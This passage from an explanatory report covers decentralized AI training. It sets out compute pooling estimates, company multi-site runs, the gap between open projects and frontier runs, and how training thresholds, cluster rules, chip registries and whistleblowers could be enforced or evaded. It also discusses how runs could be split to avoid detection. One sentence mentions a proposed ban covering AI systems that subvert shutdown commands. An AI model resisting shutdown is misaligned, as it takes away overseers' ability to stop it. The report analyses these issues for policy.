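Some newer projects are for ordinary volunteers. CrowdGPT, which began in 2026, aims to have people train a shared model with their spare computing power. Its first model, described in *Crowd-v1*, has about 658 million parameters. It too was released with random weights, so it can't yet produce coherent text. Training it on the standard 20 tokens per parameter would take about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly one ten-thousandth of the compute used to train Covenant-72B. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do that in a day and a half.

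## How much scattered compute could be pooled

The largest training run over the internet, Covenant-72B, was about as fast as 200 H100s in one data center. The world has far more hardware than that, but whether anyone can combine it depends on who owns it. A company with several data centers can assign them all to one run and pay for the fiber between them, while an open project has to persuade thousands of separate owners to take part.

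### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt training run would use spare electricity. Many American gas plants run only when demand peaks. The Rock Springs plant in Maryland, for example, produces 2% of what it could in a year and has about 800 megawatts to spare. Epoch AI picked 23 such plants in the eastern United States, with a total of 10 gigawatts, and imagined a data center near each. Together the sites would hold 3.7 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, which could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. That is about 100 times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run at the time.

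The network follows from the model and the schedule:

- Model: 72 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 4 trillion, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens.
- Time per update: batches of 1.1 billion tokens give 1.8 million updates, or 4.8 seconds for each.
- Time per exchange: about 0.25 seconds, so that the network adds no more than 5% to the run.
- Bandwidth: 72 trillion numbers × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 million gigabits, which take 0.19 seconds at 6 million gigabits per second.
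- Latency: 0.024 seconds over 4,800 kilometers of fiber, for a total of just under 0.22 seconds.
- Cost: about $60,000 per kilometer to buy and bury the fiber ($290 million), plus 240 switches at each site ($120 million).

By comparison, the data centers would cost $90 billion to build and the racks of chips another $150 billion, so the network could cost several times more than estimated without changing the conclusion. The batch size is less certain, because Epoch AI extrapolated it from smaller experiments and it is 17 times DeepSeek-V3's. If the largest useful batch were half that size, each update would take 2.4 seconds and the exchange would add 9% instead of 4.5%.

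Low-communication training would make such a network unnecessary. Suppose the sites merged their models every 30 steps, sent 4 bits per number and kept computing during the transfer. They would then have 144 seconds to send 288,000 gigabits, which requires 2,000 gigabits per second, 3,000 times less than in Epoch AI's plan. One pair of fibers can carry 25 times what the sites would need. The model would be somewhat worse, because training 23 workers separately between merges usually lowers quality.

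Low-communication training can also use less reliable links than telecom engineers normally build, which are designed to work without errors 99.999% of the time over long distances. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated DiLoCo on four sites connected by 1,000 kilometers of fiber. A model with only 22,000 parameters trained almost as well when each site missed 2% of the exchanges. Accepting that much downtime let the fiber carry only 6% more updates, while sending 5 bits per number instead of 16 tripled its capacity. Streaming DiLoCo already gets most of the benefit of sending fewer bits, because it sends 4 per number.

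Some bits still have to arrive intact. In Reddy's format, 32 numbers share one scale factor, so one wrong bit in that factor can ruin all 32. In a test on a 70-million-parameter language model, an error rate of one in a million in the scale factors ended the run. All of this comes from simulation, and nobody has measured how accurately bits must arrive late in the training of a large model.

Epoch AI expected large single sites to come first because linking sites takes extra engineering and permits, long links add points of failure, and a single campus can also run any future training method that needs heavy communication. The developer Crusoe has said that its planned 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts. But utilities hesitate to build for one huge customer that might go bankrupt, and even the largest American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over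 long distances. Epoch AI therefore predicted single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and networks of sites for anything above 10 gigawatts.

### What companies do now

Companies have already trained important models on more than one cluster. Epoch AI thinks Google split Gemini 2.5's training among two to four neighboring buildings. OpenAI needed several clusters for GPT-4.5 because the necessary compute was "not available as part of one cluster", according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, who is quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on the model. The quoted remarks don't include the distance between the clusters.

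The best public measurement of training over a long distance comes from NVIDIA, which trained its 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 on 3,072 chips in Chicago and then on the same number split between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. The chips at each site first combined their gradients, so only the combined result had to cross the long link. They sent it in pieces while they kept computing. The chips ran at 51% of their peak speed when they were all in Chicago and 49% when they were split between the two sites, a loss of about 4%. A round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds, twice what Epoch AI's rule for fiber gives for 1,000 kilometers. If the latency in the 23-site plan were doubled, the exchange would still take just under a quarter of a second.

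Microsoft has announced the most ambitious network. In October 2025 it opened a data center in Atlanta and connected it to another in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* The company has laid or repurposed 120,000 miles of fiber for the network, which will also reach future sites. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the sites can work on one training job and that they were built so far apart because of where land and power were available. But Microsoft didn't name a model the two sites had trained together. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) also describes a more ordinary use, assigning different jobs, such as fine-tuning or generating synthetic data, across the network so that fewer chips sit idle.

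Meta, by contrast, has concentrated its hardware. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus in New Albany, Ohio, where hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings work as one machine. Meta trained its Muse Wonder models on the first phase and plans to expand the campus to about 1 million chips. More than 85% of pretraining time went into useful work. Interruptions occurred about once every 47,000 chip-hours, or roughly once every five years per chip. Google assumed one failure per chip per year when it simulated Decoupled DiLoCo, so that method's advantage over conventional training is probably smaller in practice than in the simulation.

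Smaller companies can now buy a connection between sites. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the provider WhiteFiber offers two data centers 83 kilometers apart as a single cluster. *Scaling AI Across Sites* (WEKA, 2026), a supplier's advertisement, gives the link's capacity as 136,000 gigabits per second. That is 1/44 of the capacity in Epoch AI's plan, but it could carry the 16-bit gradient of a model with about 2 trillion parameters in a quarter of a second. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are also working on networks between regions.

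Companies are therefore doing both kinds of construction, and they have kept building very large campuses, as Epoch AI predicted. For them, the distance between sites now mostly affects cost and convenience.

### The gap between open projects and the largest companies

Open projects have grown very fast from a very small base. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs by open projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest company runs were growing 5-fold a year and were about 1,000 times larger. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 4 each year, and open projects would catch up in about five and a half years. A 1,000-fold gap would close in five years, so the longer estimate implies a gap of about 2,000-fold, which is closer to the actual difference between Grok 4 and Consilience 40B.

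Open projects have probably fallen further behind since then. If the largest open run had grown 20-fold a year, it would have reached about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by August 2026, a year after Consilience's last checkpoint. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and no open project is known to have finished a larger run since.

The size of the largest current company runs has to be extrapolated from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At growth of 5 times a year, the largest run would reach 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in December 2026 counting from the date of Epoch AI's estimate, or about 5 × 10^27 counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025. Companies have enough hardware for runs of this size. A cluster of 300,000 Blackwell chips running at 30% of peak speed would perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days.

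| | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest open run (FLOP) | 2.9 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Largest company run (FLOP) | 5 × 10^26 | 2.5–5 × 10^27, extrapolated |
| Gap | 1,700 times | 5,000–10,000 times |
| Years to catch up, open runs growing 20 times a year | 5.4 | 6.2–6.7 |
| Years to catch up, open runs growing 10 times a year | 11 | 12–13 |

One slow year doesn't prove that the trend has ended, since a single large project could restore it. But neither trend could last long enough for open runs to catch up with the largest company runs. Catching up would take five and a half years, and growing 20-fold a year for that long would make open runs 14 million times larger. The largest company run would by then use 3.5 × 10^30 FLOP, 70 times as much as the 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites. How far open projects can grow depends on how much hardware they can attract.

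### Folding@home and Bitcoin

Epoch AI looked for an upper limit on pooled compute in two networks that have already combined hardware from many owners. One is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, which would add up to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4 or Llama 3.

This comparison is generous in some ways. Long puts the project's peak at half as much, 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second in March 2020, and notes that it was temporary and normal capacity was much lower. Folding@home also divides its work into separate tasks, so its volunteers don't need fast connections to each other. On the other hand, graphics cards have become much faster since 2020. If a good gaming card performs 50 trillion operations per second in training, about 49,000 of them would match the higher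 figure. Pluralis's volunteer run, Node0-7.5B, attracted more than 1,700 cards, so attracting 49,000 would mean growing about 30-fold, which is ambitious but imaginable.

Bitcoin is a much larger network. Its miners take part for money, competing to solve computing puzzles that earn them new coins. Epoch AI estimated that their equipment would cost about $30 billion to build, and that the same money could build an AI data center of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Long instead measured Bitcoin by its electricity use, which was about 150 terawatt-hours in 2022, an average of 17 gigawatts. Long concluded that Bitcoin already had about a hundred times more computing capacity than the largest company.

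The two estimates differ so much because mining machines are cheap for the power they use. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan, chips and buildings cost $24 billion per gigawatt. At that price, 17 gigawatts of AI hardware would cost about $400 billion, over 13 times as much as Bitcoin's equipment. Equipment cost is the better measure here because mining machines can't train models, so someone would have to buy new hardware. Bitcoin shows that regular payments can attract tens of billions of dollars in hardware, but anyone can check the solution to a mining puzzle almost instantly, and nobody has found a reliable, low-compute way to check pretraining work.

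From these comparisons, Epoch AI concluded that the networks of open projects could grow 30 to 3,000 times, which together with longer runs would allow 50 to 5,000 times more training compute. Using Covenant-72B as the baseline gives a similar range for network growth. Its training ran at about 8 × 10^16 FLOP per second. Folding@home's peak was 30 times faster, and a gigawatt data center is almost 4,000 times faster.

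Epoch AI's statement that the current growth could last another three to six years does not follow from that range. At 20 times a year, open projects would grow 50-fold in 16 months and 5,000-fold in less than three years. Three to six years would be right for growth of about 4 times a year, which is how fast open projects were gaining on companies. Even the upper end of the range is only about as large as today's biggest company runs, and companies will be doing larger runs by the time an open project reaches it.

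### Idle chips

The total stock of AI chips is large enough for much bigger runs. Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which the largest data center held about 300,000, or less than 2%. Just 1% of the stock, running at 40% of its peak speed for 100 days, would perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as was used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI suggested that a significant fraction of the stock might be idle for long periods, but gave no measurement.

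Large companies have good reasons to use their idle chips themselves. Microsoft built its network between sites partly to keep its chips busy, and Google has shown that Decoupled DiLoCo can add chips to a run for a few hours at a time. The methods that let an open project use spare capacity also make that capacity more valuable to its owner. An outside project is most likely to get chips that are old, badly connected or available only at short notice.

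Consumer hardware is more plentiful but less suitable. Long notes that Apple's M3 Max chip can have 128 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for an H100, and uses about 100 watts instead of 700. But the M3 Max's memory is eight times slower, and the comparison leaves out computing speed, where the H100's lead is much larger. Long concedes that many small machines may do less work per watt than a data center.

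### Power bills and the price of a card's time

Volunteers normally pay for their own electricity. A gaming card that draws 450 watts uses about 1,080 kilowatt-hours in 100 days of continuous work, which costs about $180 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. A run on the scale of Folding@home's peak would cost the owners nearly $9 million in total. Renting H100s for the same amount of computing would cost about $28 million, assuming $2 an hour and 40% of peak speed. People who already own cards could therefore supply computing more cheaply than a data center if slow connections and interruptions waste less than about two-thirds of it.

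Node0-7.5B was far from meeting this condition. It processed at most 20,000 tokens per second, which two or three H100s could have done for about $5 an hour. Even if only a tenth of its 1,700 cards were running at any time, their electricity would have cost around $13 an hour. Its successor, Pluralis-8B, did much better. About 100 machines did the work of 25 H100s, which would have cost $50 an hour to rent at the same price, and the machines' cards would have used about $8 of electricity an hour.

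These figures also limit what a project can afford to pay owners. If 100 machines replace H100s worth $50 an hour, each machine's work is worth about 50 cents an hour, or a little over 40 cents after electricity. An owner who can rent out the card for more than that is better off doing so, unless the project pays in its own tokens and the owner expects their price to rise.

The most obvious alternative for owners is to sell inference, which means running finished models for paying users. A model that fits on one machine loses nothing to slow connections between machines, so a scattered card is more competitive at inference than at training. Customers also pay for answers immediately, while a training project has to pay contributors for months before it has a model to sell. Owners' earnings would depend on how steadily customers use their cards. Inference is probably the better business for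 anyone with steady customers. That leaves training with idle hours, volunteers and owners who want a share in the finished model. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because it is the same kind of work as inference and an owner could easily switch between the two.

### The optimists' case

The most confident forecasts come from people with a financial interest in them. Long, writing for Pluralis, argued in 2024 that contributors could use cheap power from small sources, such as landfill gas, and avoid the cost of cooling, which Long put at about 40% of a data center's operating expenses. The saving looks smaller in Epoch AI's plan, where cooling and all other overheads take about a quarter of the electricity and the chips cost far more than the power. Long's main argument, however, is that users prefer the best model, so a decentralized network could win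 even with expensive training if it assembled more computing power than any company.

Jake Brukhman goes further in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), describing decentralized training as a third competitor that is closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. Brukhman founded CoinFund, a crypto investment firm that has invested in Pluralis and Prime Intellect. His claim fairly described growth rates up to 2025, but it does not fit 2026, when the largest finished open run was less than twice the size of the previous one.

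Even the Decentralization Research Center, which favors decentralization, is more cautious. It interviewed 36 people for *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026) and found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, though working alternatives exist for everything else. It also argues that these alternatives can be useful without matching the largest models.

Epoch AI expects methods for saving bandwidth to work at the scale of the largest models, and thinks the problems of unreliable machines and untrustworthy contributors can be solved. But its worked example doesn't reach that scale. Starting from INTELLECT-1, it calculates that smaller messages would allow 64 times more compute and that overlapping transfers with computation would add a further factor of 4, for a total of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This is one-thirtieth of the compute used to train Grok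 4, and closing the gap would require stronger compression, better connections or larger machines.

Unlike the optimists, Epoch AI thinks open projects are unlikely to assemble enough hardware to reach the frontier this decade. The evidence from 2026 supports this view. An open project would need more chips than a leading company, because distributed training is less efficient, and would have to persuade owners who have other uses for their chips to contribute them. A training run of around 10^25 FLOP is a more realistic goal. That is about 20 times the compute used for Covenant-72B, and a network half the size of Folding@home at its peak could supply it.

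## Whether limits on training compute can still be enforced

Governments can limit AI training by regulating the model or the hardware. A training threshold gives a developer legal duties, or bans the training, once a model's total training compute passes a certain number of FLOP. A cluster threshold requires owners to register or report linked hardware above a certain size. To enforce either rule against a developer who ignores it, a government has to find the run. Spreading the chips across several sites doesn't affect whether a run passes a training threshold, but it can keep the hardware below a cluster threshold and makes the run harder to find.

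The European Union and California have training compute thresholds in law. The most detailed proposal for much stricter limits is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty would halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities.

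| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Training threshold | Cluster threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | law | 10^25 FLOP: safety duties | none |
| California's SB 53 | law | 10^26 FLOP: transparency duties | none |
| US Executive Order 14110 | rescinded January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP: reporting | 10^20 operations per second in one data center |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | proposal | 10^22 FLOP: approval and monitoring; 10^24 FLOP: ban | more than 16 H100-equivalents |
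| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | bill, not passed | none; capabilities decide | none |

### Duties that follow the model

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) describe such models as posing systemic risks, and the Commission can designate other models as posing them too. According to the news site PPC Land, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, and must explain how they estimated the compute.

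California's threshold is ten times higher. The law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), explains that the compute counted toward it includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This matters because reinforcement learning is the easiest part of training to move to distant machines.

Neither law's threshold depends on where the chips are. If anything, a FLOP threshold is slightly stricter for decentralized training, which uses compute less efficiently. If decentralized training needs 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same quality, a decentralized run of 10^25 FLOP produces a model only as good as a centralized run of 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP would.

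Open projects have not yet come close to either threshold. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's figure and one two-hundredth of California's. But such projects could realistically aim for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which would reach the EU threshold. Their compute could then be hard to count. Covenant AI had to estimate how much text its workers had processed, and nearly a third of their submissions never went into the model. A developer in that position would need to know whether the unused work counts toward the threshold.

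It may also be unclear who has to comply. INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B each had a company behind it that regulators could have contacted. A fully decentralized run would have no obvious developer, and each contributor might have supplied only a tiny share of the total compute.

Small organizations can also fall outside a law because of their revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, notes that SB 53 requires a published safety framework only from developers with annual revenues above $500 million. An open project could therefore pass 10^26 FLOP without having to publish a framework. In the text of the law (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), California's legislature accepts that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

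SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, also included a cost test. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the figure was $100 million, calculated at the average market price of cloud computing. Under that wording, volunteers' chips would have counted toward the cost as if the developer had rented them.

The newest federal proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, drops compute thresholds. Sanders and Casar announced the bill in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Developers could not get around a capability test by using less compute or spreading it out, but a regulator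 can test only the models it knows about. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to regulate capabilities, but they chose FLOP because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

### Which chips count as one cluster

Spreading chips across sites affects cluster thresholds more, because these depend on which chips count as one cluster. Executive Order 14110's definition covered machines in a single data center, connected by links of more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, about that of 100,000 H100s. Two sites of 60,000 H100s each would not have met this definition, even if they were training the same model. The order's separate requirement to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP would still have applied.

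Other rules depend on the size of the site. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes AI safeguards. LegisLetter's *S. 4214*, a summary of the bill, puts the limit at 20 megawatts for sites with very dense racks or liquid cooling. Inspectors can easily check a site's power supply, but they can't tell from it whether the site is working with others.

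Scher and colleagues try to close this gap. Their treaty counts chips as a cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The last condition covers a training run spread across sites, whatever its connection speed. The 16-chip limit also applies to memory, because a site with little memory cannot hold a full copy of a large model. A single Covenant-72B worker has eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s, and would exceed the limit.

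The broader definition is harder to apply. An inspector can count chips and check a cable's speed, but needs evidence of what the chips are doing to show that they are working with chips elsewhere.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. This reasoning holds only if each cluster trains alone. In a 2026 study, also from MIRI, Rahman found that decentralized training could exceed existing and proposed thresholds, at costs that rise steeply with scale.

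### Finding a scattered run

Large data centers are easy to find from their power lines and heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect great difficulty below 100. They also rate how useful each method would be for checking another country's declarations:

| Method | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
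|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring | very useful | – | – | – |
| Satellites and aircraft | very useful | somewhat | – | – |
| Inspections | very useful | very useful | very useful | somewhat |
| Sales and supply records | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Whistleblowers | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |

Enforcement at small sites therefore has to rely on records and people instead of satellites and power meters. These ratings are the team's judgments, and nobody has tested them on a real decentralized training run.

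In 2025 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, made the best case against alarm in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They argued that only about a dozen companies owned enough data centers to train a frontier model, even across many sites, so a government could track their chip purchases. Cloud companies already record how much computing and network traffic each customer uses. A developer who secretly built many small sites would still have to buy scarce chips and lay a lot of fiber, and both would attract attention.

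The point about ownership still holds for the largest models. The point about fiber is weaker, because low-communication training can cut the necessary bandwidth by a factor of hundreds or thousands. The argument also barely applies to fixed thresholds, which fall further below the compute used for frontier models every year. About 3,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed for 100 days perform 10^25 FLOP. That is 0.02% of the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025, and well over a dozen organizations own that many.

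Epoch AI concludes that governments cannot rely on large data centers to regulate models small enough to train on a decentralized network. The largest known open run used about half of the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so monitoring data centers would not be enough to enforce the treaty's ban. Open projects may be able to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the next few years. Monitoring data centers is still a reasonable way to enforce a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

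Better algorithms also make limits on training compute harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same control over capabilities, a regulator would have to lower a 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. At that point the rule would apply to ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could monitor these, and think it would be wrong to do so.

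Kryś and colleagues are most concerned about developers who rent chips. A developer could divide one training run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees the total compute, a tactic the researchers call compute structuring. Low-communication methods make this much more feasible because the parts of the run need to exchange little data. A provider might notice traffic between its machines and those elsewhere, but would need information from the other providers to interpret it. In mid-2025, Kryś and colleagues judged that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was too slow to deal with the risk, though they were unsure how likely anyone was to try compute structuring.

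Heim and Pilz proposed that governments have providers share information. The two sides therefore agree on the remedy and disagree mainly about how urgent it is. Transformer itself cautions that a shift towards reinforcement learning could make large sites and big fiber networks less reliable signs of training.

### Stopping a run that has no owner

Proposals for dealing with dangerous AI often assume that a government could order someone to stop training or running a model. Publishing a model's parameters weakens this option but does not remove it, because anyone who wants to serve a large model to many users still needs expensive chips, which are mostly in central clusters. Kryś and colleagues fear that true peer-to-peer networks would remove the option. The machines would coordinate directly with each other, accept newcomers without anyone's approval and reorganize whenever one dropped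 out. If a court ordered one participant to stop, the others would carry on. People in the field recognize this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution.

The main open runs so far relied on central services that could have been used to shut them down. Covenant-72B's updates all passed through Cloudflare, and Pluralis used its own server to control who could join its run. A network that pays to attract hardware would also lose much of it if the payments stopped. Runs that are hard to shut down are therefore a concern for the systems these projects hope to build, rather than those they have built so far. Even a successful shutdown would only stop further training, since every worker with a full copy of the model could keep it.

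*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says the ban would cover systems that can subvert shutdown commands. That addresses models that resist a shutdown order, but it would not help with a network in which nobody can carry out the order.

Supporters of decentralization see the lack of a central authority as its main benefit. If a few companies control the most capable AI, they could gain great economic and political power, and everyone else would have little say. Clark writes that distributed training could move the frontier from these companies to "a larger federated collective". Kryś and colleagues add that people could contribute private data without handing it over, which might produce models better suited to local needs.

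Strict enforcement also concentrates power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse a system that centralizes chips and tracks researchers. They consider the alternative worse, because if a private company built a controllable superintelligence, one to ten people might control it.

How much decentralization would limit this power depends on scale. The largest companies use thousands of times more compute than open projects, and Kryś and colleagues expect them to adopt any useful new method quickly. Open runs are currently too small to limit this power much, but their small size also makes them less dangerous. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defenses keep up. The benefits of private data and local models don't require frontier scale, so they are the stronger reason to leave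 today's projects alone.

### Remedies

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of how to check compliance. It is based on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts, and covers six approaches: security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own. But a violator will evade the weakest part of the system, so close monitoring of declared data centers is of little use if undeclared chips are easy to hide.

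Baker and colleagues limit their study to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, or roughly 10^25 FLOP or more. They count chips in many locations as one cluster only if a single entity controls them. Their methods therefore suit a company with scattered sites better than a network of independent owners. They exclude smaller-scale computing partly because checking it could mean monitoring consumer hardware.

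| Measure | What it could reveal | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Notification by developers | runs by developers who obey the law | required in the EU above 10^25 FLOP |
| Whistleblower programs | undeclared runs and hidden chips | legal protection in California; the treaty's international protections are a proposal |
| Reporting by cloud providers | runs divided among providers | providers have usage data, but had no adequate way to combine it in mid-2025 |
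| Chip registry | who owns enough chips for a large run | proposal |
| Location verification | whether chips are where their owners say | early technology, not robust against states |
| International inspections | whether a suspected site contains AI chips | proposal, with precedents in arms control |

**Chip registries.** Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days to list every cluster above the limit, including the location, type, number and connections of its chips. Countries would update the list every 90 days and announce transfers two weeks ahead. New chips would be fairly easy to add, since one company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Older chips would be harder to add. The team estimates that smugglers have already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China, and that 100,000 of them in one cluster could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours.

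The registry would also leave out most of the hardware that matters for decentralized training. Owners of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer would not have to register, and governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to watch for people combining unregistered chips. A registry of every large chip would work better against decentralized runs, but it would cover many more harmless owners.

**Location verification.** Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that existing chips had no tracking firmware. Manufacturers could add it through updates, but owners could decline to install them. They cite an estimate that more secure features built into the chip would take two to five years to develop. Even reliable location data would not show what a chip is doing, so a training run spread across many sites could look normal if every chip stayed at its registered address.

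Chips that recorded their own activity would solve this, since the record would be the same wherever the chip was. Several manufacturers sell or plan to sell chips with Confidential Computing, a security feature that could support such checks. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test models without exposing them. Baker and colleagues expect that determined attackers could break the current versions, and chips without secure features might need replacing.

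The draft treaty would require a country to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. That may be enough for hidden data centers, but Pluralis-8B alone used 330 outside machines, and 20 inspections would have covered 6% of them. One inspection could still expose a run if the machine's records led to the others.

The treaty would also let inspectors restrict the network between chips in approved facilities, so that the chips could run finished models but not train new ones. Low-communication training weakens this safeguard, which relies on training needing far more bandwidth than running a model. Inspectors would have to combine the network limits with other checks, such as repeating some of the declared work to see whether the results match.

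**Whistleblowers.** Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use. California already has a basic version. SB 53 extends protections to whistleblowers and sets up a way to report critical safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The draft treaty would add incentives, anonymous reporting channels and asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

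Decentralizing a training run may make this measure more effective, because more people are likely to know about the run. If each person independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 10% with ten people, 63% with 100 and 95% with 300. But real participants don't decide independently, and a group that shares a cause may keep its secret much better. Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of these programs is unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

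Reporting by cloud providers may be the most practical next step against training runs on rented chips, because the providers already hold much of the necessary information. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a provider's failure to report a violation as a sign that it may be complicit, which would give providers a reason to look for violations. Reporting would not cover machines that contributors own.

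These measures are much more promising for a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP than for one of 10^24. They are also more likely to catch companies, which have employees, suppliers and bank accounts, than a loose network of volunteers. But a volunteer network needs to recruit openly to grow, which makes the project easy to find even if its machines are hard to locate.

### Restricting the research

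Limits on compute can make research into low-communication training more valuable. DeepSeek's engineers, for example, adapted their methods to the slower links of the export-compliant H800 chip. Whether training thresholds have a similar effect depends on how strict they are. Complying with the duties in the EU and California costs far less than distributing a large training run across many sites, so companies have little reason to distribute runs to avoid them. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would give them a stronger reason, because a developer could not comply and still train the model.

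Most of this research so far has been done for reasons other than evading limits on compute, such as keeping training running when chips fail, using power from several sites, and training without a large data center. Epoch AI also mentions reusing older hardware as a reason for Google's and Meta's work. The field would probably keep advancing even if there were no limits on compute.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict the research too. Article VIII of their treaty covers distributed or decentralized training methods that would make it possible to develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the thresholds. A technical body would classify each topic as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work under supervision, but countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Approved training runs above 10^22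 FLOP could use only methods on an official list.

Scher and colleagues argue that a limit on chips cannot last if researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer or more widely scattered chips. They also think enforcement is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. They point to precedents such as the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to avoid certain genetic experiments.

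The precedents fit this field poorly. DiLoCo, DeMo and SparseLoCo are already public, and several teams have released working code. A ban could slow improvements but could not make people forget the existing methods. Far more than 5,000 people could build on these methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions have basic technical knowledge. Another of their examples, the US restrictions on cryptography, lasted only until 1996, and strong encryption is now in everyday use.

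Dangerous methods would also be hard to separate from useful ones. Decoupled DiLoCo lets a data center keep training when chips fail, and the same design lets distant sites work together. Compression saves money inside one company's network and makes training over home connections possible. A restriction would cover all of this work if it were based on a method's possible effects, but would miss most of it if it were based on the researchers' intentions.

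The controlled category partly solves this problem. A government could let companies develop fault-tolerant training in monitored facilities and restrict only work on combining thousands of small, independently owned machines. Google's experiments with Decoupled DiLoCo used at most 16 workers, each a whole cluster, so the two kinds of research do differ in practice. But they share many underlying techniques, and open projects also need the second kind to train legitimate models far below any threshold. Restricting it would make sense only as part of a treaty as strict as the one Scher and colleagues propose. Better reporting by cloud providers and stronger protection for whistleblowers would do more to enforce the thresholds now in law, with much less burden.

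## Whether pooling hardware weakens export controls

Export controls limit which chips developers can get, unlike training thresholds, which limit what developers do with the chips they have. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Low-communication training could weaken these controls if it let Chinese developers combine chips that would otherwise be too scattered, old or slow to train a large model.

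### From link speed to processing speed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set out the first version of the rules. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, wanted to limit China's use of advanced computing for military modernization, intelligence and surveillance. Exporters needed a license to send listed chips to China, and the bureau would normally refuse one. The rule also restricted equipment for making advanced chips.

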